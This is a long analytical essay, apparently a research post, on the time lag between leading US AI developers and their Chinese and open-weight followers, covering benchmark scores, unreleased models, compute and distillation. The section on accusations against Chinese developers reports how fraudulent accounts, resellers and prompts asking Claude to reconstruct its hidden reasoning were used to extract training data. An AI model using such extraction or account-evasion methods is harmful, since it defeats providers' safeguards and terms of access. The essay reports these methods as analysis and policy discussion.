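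Fable 5.2 broke the tie with a score of 174. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted before GPT-6 Astra came out, had predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 scored at the top of the range. At the trend's pace of 14 points a year, its five-point lead equals more than four months of progress.

OpenAI closed the gap in about a week. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and Epoch AI has it matching Fable on the ECI, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That implies a score of about 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also puts the two models at the top of the index, though neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees' work.

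### Different tests, different leaders

In September 2026, three comparisons of the same two models disagreed on whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra an early ECI score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on the Intelligence Index, five points behind Fable 5.1. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), that comparison used an outdated version of the index, and both models scored 53 on the current version.

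Lee's breakdown by subject suggests why the choice of tests matters so much. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

The pattern was similar in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). Fable 5.2 led on factual knowledge and physics reasoning, while Astra led on agentic scientific work and on building interactive 3D scenes. Mowshowitz points out that Fable 5.2 leads overall only at its maximum effort setting, where it uses the most computing power on each answer. One level lower, it ties with Astra at 62.

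GPT-6.2 Astra also led on GDPx, the test built from professional work, but some of that lead has little to do with greater intelligence. In SemiAnalysis results that Mowshowitz quotes, Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Customers might well pay for this behavior, but a rival could probably copy it faster than it could copy a general increase in ability.

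The leaders also differ in price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A company whose models are only as capable as its rivals' can therefore still be a much better choice for customers who run millions of tasks.

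### Meta, xAI and Google in the summer of 2026

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 155.1 in May. By this measure, Meta was 62 days behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the first models to score at least that high.

In the September data, Muse Spark's score fell to 152.6, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025, so the lag more than doubled to 141 days. The score's interval runs from 150.7 to 156.6. The lag would still be 141 days at the low end, but only 34 days at the high end, where Muse Spark would match models from early March.

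Meta's lag had grown by August. The table gives the best model that each of six followers had in Epoch AI's data on 1 September, with the lag on the day of release:

| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 133 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 157.1 | 161 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | 150 days |
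| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | 188 days |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August 2026 | 155.2 | 189 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | 181 days |

All six models were within 2.2 points of one another, less than the uncertainty on any of their scores, so their order means little. But the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were both more than four points above Kimi K3. At the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic were at the top, with a gap between them and a group of American and Chinese companies whose index scores were too close to rank. An average lag for "closed American models" would have been misleading, because three of the five main American developers were in that group.

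xAI has fallen further behind. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 146.9, just below the 147.1 that OpenAI's o3 had reached 84 days earlier. Thirteen months later, Grok 4.6 was 188 days behind. Given the interval on its score, the lag could be anywhere from 160 to 244 days, so the decline is unlikely to be a measurement error. In November, xAI also had no model on what Artificial Analysis calls the cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on it.

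Meta was closer in coding. In early September, its Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index as Claude Fable 5, which was 86 days old, and GPT-6 Astra, which had just come out. If no earlier model had matched Fable 5's score, Meta was at most three months behind in coding.

Google's case shows that a company's lag can reveal little about what it is about to release. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, the only Google models that Epoch AI scored until October were from the Flash series, which are smaller and cheaper, and the open-weight Gemma series. On 12 October, Google's lag was about seven months, measured from when OpenAI had passed the level of Google's best released model. On 13 October, Google publicly released Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with the 42-day-old Fable 5.1, and Google's lag fell to six weeks. Google had already trained Argon while its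 lag was still about seven months, and some of its partners had been using the model since 30 September.

### Models that existed before customers could use them

Epoch AI's data contains an early example of a large hidden lead. It lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. DeepSeek released R1 between those dates, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.7, which was 3 points below o1, the best released model at the time, and more than 7 points below o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. If the December version of o3 was about as capable as the April release, the real gap was more than twice the public one at a time when many measurements showed followers at their closest.

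Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, available from 7 April 2026 to selected organisations only, is a similar case. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Sets New AI Benchmark Over OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) describes Fable 5, released 63 days later, as the first publicly available model of the same class. Epoch AI's September data has no general score for Mythos Preview, but if it was as strong overall as Fable 5, it was 4 points above the index's record on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic would then have taken the lead in April instead of June, and OpenAI's 180-day lead would have lasted 117 days.

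OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for at least several weeks. OpenAI's launch announcement says Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The newsletter *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* says OpenAI spent weeks before the launch previewing those results and explaining why the model's hacking ability called for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in late September. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 168 on the ECI, one point below GPT-6 Astra. The shelved model was presumably stronger than Sol, so for part of that autumn OpenAI may well have had a model more capable than any on the public index.

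OpenAI's results in mathematics give some evidence of what it has kept unreleased since then. On 18 October 2026, about a month before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In papers dated 4 December, more than two weeks after that release, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. If the same internal model produced both results, OpenAI had been using it for at least 47 days without releasing it. The model may be unusually good at mathematics but not at other tasks, so it would not necessarily raise the frontier on a general index.

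The known waits vary widely:

| Model | First known sign of it | Public release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's announcement, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Mythos class | Access for selected organisations, 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 63 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematical results | from 3 September 2026 | several weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Access for partners, 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
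| GPT-6.1 Astra | Report that OpenAI had shelved it, September 2026 | none | |

Every wait in the table is a minimum, because a company's own staff can use a model before anyone outside hears of it. The sample is also skewed towards models that companies wanted to talk about early. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, also covers internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the first model it has deployed *externally* at its "High" level of ability to improve AI. That wording does not rule out an earlier internal model at the same level.

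### How waiting changes the measured lag

Suppose a leader finishes a model and waits before releasing it, and a follower later finishes an equally good model and also waits. Then:

time between the two models being finished = public lag + leader's wait − follower's wait

Kimi K3 came out 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to reach its level. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.4 Pro for 60 days before release and Moonshot had held Kimi K3 for 20, Moonshot would really have been 133 + 60 − 20 = 173 days behind. If both companies had waited equally long, the real lag would also have been 133 days. Release dates therefore understate a lag only when the leader holds its model back longer than the follower does.

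Followers do have unreleased models. Epoch AI's data dates the publication of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to 5 September 2025 and the version it tested to 24 September, 19 days later. But followers probably have less reason to wait. Two of the leaders' documented reasons are hacking ability that goes beyond anything already public and a failed safety test before launch. A model that only matches what competitors already sell adds less new risk, and its developer loses sales with every week of delay. (Releasing a model also lets followers train on its outputs, which gives a leader one more reason to hold back.)

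The score gap needs a separate adjustment for unreleased models. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about 1.2 points a month, so a leader whose best internal model is two months ahead of its best released one has an advantage roughly 2.3 points larger than the index shows. For o3, the difference was more than 4 points, because OpenAI waited longer to release it and reasoning models were improving quickly.

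Unreleased models can just as easily make the public gap between two leaders wider than the real one. On 9 November, Anthropic led OpenAI by five points among released models. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and it must have been nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out. The gap between the two companies' best models, released or not, was therefore much smaller than five points, unless Anthropic also had a better unreleased model.

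### Competition shortens the wait

A company loses customers if it holds back a finished model while a rival sells a better one, and the leaders are now so close that this can happen within days. OpenAI and Anthropic released record-level models on the same day in February 2026, two days apart in September and about a week apart in November. The timing could be partly coincidence, but it is also what we would expect if both companies had models nearly ready and neither wanted to be second for long.

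OpenAI's pace also suggests a short wait between finishing a model and releasing it. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it released a new top or near-top model every 57 days on average. This does not prove that the wait was short, since a company could release a model every two months and still hold each one for six months. But a six-month wait would mean that OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready in mid-May and held it back through the 86 days when Anthropic led with Fable 5. It seems much more likely that OpenAI had no model that strong in June.

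Safety concerns, by contrast, push companies to delay releases, and they have become more important as models have become better at hacking. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public despite the commercial cost, and OpenAI gave up a flagship release. If stricter tests or government rules lengthen the wait before release at the leading companies but not at their followers, public lags will shrink even if followers are no faster at building models.

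For 2026, adding one to three months to the public lag of the best followers seems reasonable. One month fits if leaders usually wait about as long to release a model as Anthropic did with the Mythos class, and followers wait a few weeks. Three months fits if waits are closer to the one for o3. Adding this range to Epoch AI's average lag of four months for early 2026 gives a gap of five to seven months between the leaders' best models, released or not, and equally good ones from open-weight developers. Epoch AI's stricter figure of six months, which makes no allowance for ties, becomes seven to nine.

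## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and after: how followers catch up

OpenAI's o1-preview showed in September 2024 that a language model gets much better at mathematics and programming if it learns to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI did not explain how to train such a model. DeepSeek released R1 and published its method 130 days after o1-preview came out. R1's scores were close to o1's on several of the same tests.

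### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's announcement reported that o1 solved about 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with about 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Its charts showed accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. Competitors could therefore learn that the approach worked, that it kept improving with more computation, and roughly what good reasoning looked like.

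OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, its training data or the details of the rewards used to train it. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage. With enough examples of the full reasoning, a rival could have trained its own model to imitate o1's.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from its general model V3. In a first experiment, called R1-Zero, it used reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers a simple program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a correct answer earned a higher reward than a wrong one. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

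score = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely and the rest less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. But if all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a starting model that succeeds at least sometimes.

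R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, though its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable worked solutions and then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and 71.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The full o1 of December 2024 scored 79.2% and 75.7%, respectively. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and guesses that o1's took ten times as many.

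OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing o1's hidden reasoning, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek could have managed without that reasoning. The evidence is slightly weaker because DeepSeek later acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but those answers would not have included o1's hidden reasoning.

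### What R1 gave to everyone else

DeepSeek published R1's weights along with the method, under a licence that lets others train models on R1's outputs. It also let users read R1's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's. Within months, competent teams could repeat the training, build on R1 itself or train their own models on its reasoning.

DeepSeek demonstrated the copying itself. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's count, and trained existing Qwen models on them:

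| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's examples, and that version scored only 47.0% on the AIME. For a small model, training on R1's examples took less compute and worked better than learning to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

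Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek's example. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports an industry view that other Chinese developers keep up because DeepSeek supplies a strong base model, so they only have to do the later stages of training. This does not fully describe Moonshot, which trained its own base model for Kimi K2, though with a design close to DeepSeek's.

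Published models help Western companies too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia, reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, and that the American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on text from Kimi K2.5. The leaders can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Moonshot can, so publication narrows the gap only when followers learn something from it that the leaders already know.

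### Ideas, staff, prices and theft

Often the most useful information is that something can be done at all. Epoch AI's essay compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had. Its example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing little more than the general design. It scored 80.3% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold's 90.2%, with perhaps half the computing power. After o1, several companies had reasoning models within months. (Ho had heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks, but this is hearsay.)

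A follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need to train its own, which might take three months. In practice, it must also find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy the leaders' conclusions.

Staff carry some of those details when they change jobs. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* describes American companies recruiting key people from one another for what they know, and says knowledge spreads this way "at high cost and slowly". Conversations between friends at different companies spread it more cheaply. But job moves may help the leaders as much as the followers, because people also move to the leaders, who pay better. By Ho's figures, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or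 Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 3.6-fold in six months. It fell much faster in one case, where the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science went from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These are the costs of running a model, but they also affect the cost of training one, because a model in reinforcement learning has to write enormous numbers of trial answers. A follower that arrives six months late can therefore generate many more of them for the same money. The leader benefits from the same lower prices, but by then it is working on something harder.

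Stolen weights would give a follower the leader's model at once, with no training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists industrial espionage as one of three ways China tries to get round American chip controls, alongside distillation and obtaining more computing power. There is no well-documented public case of a Chinese developer using the stolen weights of a leading American model. The measured lags are also evidence against such theft, at least for released models, since a company with those weights would not need four months to match them.

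### How distillation works

In the original sense of distillation, from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a smaller "student" model is trained to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token at each point in a text. Companies that sell access to a model do not normally reveal all these probabilities, so a competitor trains its student to predict the teacher's finished text token by token. Lambert points out that this is really training on synthetic data, but people now call it distillation as well.

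According to CNAS, a developer can ask a teacher model for new tasks and worked examples, extract its reasoning, have it remove errors from existing data, or use it to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading requires a capable model when the work is hard to check, such as the conversion of a large program into another language, but not when it is a simple sum.

Reasoning seems to be the most valuable part of the text a student model trains on. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which solved 0.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K before training. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.4%, but training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to between 52% and 55%. Reasoning helped much less on the harder problems of MATH, where the student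 solved 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on reasoning, depending on which model supplied it.

Distillation can even make an already good student model worse. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a Qwen model solved 68.4% of a set of mathematics problems before distillation from a larger Qwen model and 67.8% afterwards. When the training text left out the teacher's reasoning, it solved only 31.4%. Hiding the reasoning can therefore be an effective defence, at least against a developer who trains on bare answers without further care, though a determined developer can ask for the reasoning indirectly.

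The strongest teacher is also not always the best. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that on tasks where distillation worked badly, a stronger teacher brought no consistent advantage. Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, says the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. A follower may therefore not need access to the newest closed model, which matters for the dispute between the United States and China.

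Distillation also tends to copy only what the developer asks the teacher model about. Smaller models often lack the teacher's broad factual knowledge, and safety filters can keep whole subjects out of the training text. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests because Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

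### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic gave the most detailed account of large-scale copying in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The token estimates in this table use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

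| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding, use of tools |

Claude's normal service does not show its full reasoning, so DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. The companies reached Claude through reselling services, which replaced accounts when Anthropic closed them.

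The amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax are large. For comparison, DeepSeek's demonstration with the Qwen models used about 4 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 used about 20 billion at a comparable stage of training. DeepSeek used Claude much less, and Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. But Anthropic could count only the use it detected on its own service. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions.

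The US government adopted the complaint that spring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

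The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists specific allegations, including that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The advisory also disputes the $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's model because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. It is more cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

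One of the agencies' allegations looks doubtful. Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports their claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (posting as natolambert) says Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 text late in training, but hardly enough to explain most of what K3 can do.

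American companies disagree about the remedy. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Meta and Microsoft in a public letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation, as a normal technique, with unauthorised access to data. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, and Meta advertised its own use of distillation when it released Muse Glimmer in August. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell the models that others copy.

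### The main cause, or one of several?

Chinese officials gave much the same defence as Nvidia, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitment. Reuters also found distillation throughout more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to train a Qwen model.

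A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS sides with the official. It argues that companies in a very competitive market would not spend so much on distillation if it didn't work, and that China has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so the companies must be getting it elsewhere. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that distillation is worth paying for, which would be true even if it saved a company just two weeks.

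People who train models object that the biggest gains now come at a later stage, from reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils. He says that copied text mostly helps a model begin to solve a kind of problem. Most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning, which needs the model's own attempts because another model's answers do not show where this one goes wrong. The hard parts are building varied tasks and graders that the model can't fool, and a developer can't get those from Claude. Lambert agrees, and expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. He still thinks it is useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and a follower has nothing to start from.

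This evidence fits distillation as one factor among several better than as the main cause. R1-Zero closed most of the gap to o1 on mathematics without any copied reasoning texts, and DeepSeek's recorded use of Claude was small. The case for distillation as the main cause is stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. It is probably also stronger for agent work than for mathematics, since all three of Anthropic's cases involved agent work.

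### Why copying keeps followers close but behind

A student model trained only to predict its teacher's text does best by reproducing that text, including its mistakes. The follower will also be late. If it starts collecting text the day a model comes out, and spends one month collecting and three months training, it will be about four months behind that model even if everything works, and the leader may have released another by then.

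A distilled model can nevertheless surpass the model it learned from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. But Anthropic had Opus itself and could add its own newer methods. A follower that wants to pass the leaders also has to add something they don't have, which it can't get by copying them.

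The whole process can settle into a steady gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development, assumes that diffusion grows with the gap between two countries, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy. In the simplest version of this idea, the leader's own research adds *a* points a year to its score, the follower's own research adds *b*, and copying closes a fraction *k* of the gap *G* each year:

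change in G per year = a − b − kG

The gap stops changing when G = (a − b) / k. If the leader gains 14 points a year, as the frontier recently has on the ECI, while the follower gains 6 by its own work and *k* is 1, the gap settles at 8 points. It shrinks when it is wider than that and grows when it is narrower. Easier copying makes the steady gap smaller, but it reaches zero only if the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's. (The 6 and the 1 are invented, chosen to give the 8 points that Epoch AI measured in early 2026.)

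Lambert (2026) observes a similar pattern in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. He puts the gap at about six months and says it is holding steady, although every few months a strong open-weight release leads people to think it is about to close. He thinks a lag of six to nine months is by far the most likely future, partly because open-weight developers constantly distil the strongest closed models they can reach. He is surprised that the gap isn't wider, given how much more the American leaders can spend. One possible explanation is that each further gain in ability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a large advantage in resources produces only a modest one in performance. Lambert is a prominent advocate of open models, so he has no obvious motive to deny that they are catching up.

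SemiAnalysis sees a cycle rather than a steady gap: a leader pulls ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out how it was done and catch up, faster each time. The 17-benchmark study supports the idea of a cycle, since the lag it measured was shortest around R1 and then grew. This can be reconciled with a steady gap, because a lag that rises and falls around an average of six months is steady over several years. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to have trained for. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was well below Lambert's range at launch, but that is when a lag is at its lowest.

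Lambert allows that open models could win, but only with a fundamental discovery, such as a hundredfold drop in training costs or a way to combine separately trained parts of models. He considers China the most likely place for it, because its developers share their methods and build on one another's work.

### What would happen if distillation stopped

Nobody has measured how many months distillation shortens the lag by. CNAS explains that a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied text and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

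The closest thing to an estimate comes from Ho, writing for Epoch AI, and it covers computing power rather than time. He guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power. He bases this on scattered cases. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, and people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. A several-fold saving is large, but not enough to cancel the leaders' roughly tenfold advantage in computing power.

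In an essay on its website, Anthropic says Chinese developers are close behind because of a combination of talent, loopholes in chip controls and distillation. In a passage quoted by HODL FM, it writes that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close the loopholes and stop distillation. Anthropic wants both measures, and its forecast doesn't separate their effects.

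A steady gap doesn't show how much a follower depends on copying. In the equation above, a follower stays 8 points behind if its own research adds 6 points a year and *k* is 1, or if its research adds 12 points a year and *k* is 0.25. If all copying stopped, the first follower would be 16 points behind after a year, or about fourteen months at the frontier's pace. The second would be 10 points behind, or under nine months. Stopping distillation alone would have a smaller effect, since followers could still learn from published methods, published weights and one another.

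Hacking offers a rough natural experiment on whether followers need to copy leading models to keep up. The public versions of the leading closed models refuse much of this work, so followers can copy relatively little of it directly. Yet GLM-5.3 was only a little over four months behind in hacking when it launched in August 2026, no further than the best followers usually are in general ability. This suggests that a follower can keep up without much direct copying, though Z.ai may have copied general programming skills that also help with hacking.

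Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, by a writer who had visited most of the leading Chinese developers, predicts a "temporary setback" if those developers lose access to Claude's answers. The independent companies would suffer most, because they lack data of their own and Claude's answers are a cheap way to buy it. Developers inside large companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen team, can use data from their parent's business. Anthropic's accusation in June that Alibaba used some 25,000 fraudulent accounts weakens that distinction, but the article's main argument still holds. China has plenty of experts who could write training data, and companies would start paying them if the cheaper source disappeared.

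A complete stop to distillation is unlikely. Lambert considers it almost impossible while the leaders sell access to their models through so many channels, and a follower that loses access to Claude can still train on outputs from Kimi or GLM. A partial stop would probably delay followers by some months in new fields, where only closed models can provide good example answers, and by much less where strong open-weight models can already serve as teachers.

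## Computing power: how much less Chinese developers have, and what it costs them

Chinese developers stay within months of the American leaders despite a large shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The shortage probably hampers the final training of a model less than it hampers the earlier experiments and serving users afterwards. This is one reason the lag can be only months despite a sevenfold difference in computing power.

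### Who has the chips

The estimate relies on customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, so trade data can show where they go next. China's 10% includes the chips it makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, so the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

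Smuggling makes China's share less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an April estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 *H100-equivalents* into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total. If customs records missed all of the smuggled chips, China's share would be about 15%, still a fifth of the American share.

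Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, we can't infer from ownership how much each AI developer can use. OpenAI rents most of its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google divides its own chips among Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI could not tell which of these uses was largest. Comparisons of computing power are therefore more reliable between countries than between developers.

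### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The gap is even wider between the largest single sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They estimated how much power the computers in each building could use from the amount of heat its cooling units could remove, which they judged by the units' type, size and number. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Signs such as moving fans suggested that three of the four were running.

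They then estimated which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. The three working buildings probably hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a wide margin of error (36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

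Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 H100-equivalents at the Horinger site by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Other Chinese sites may grow faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 at a centre ByteDance may be using, and projects 388,000 there in the third quarter of 2027. That would still be about a third of what Colossus 2 has now.

### Kimi K2.5 against Grok 4

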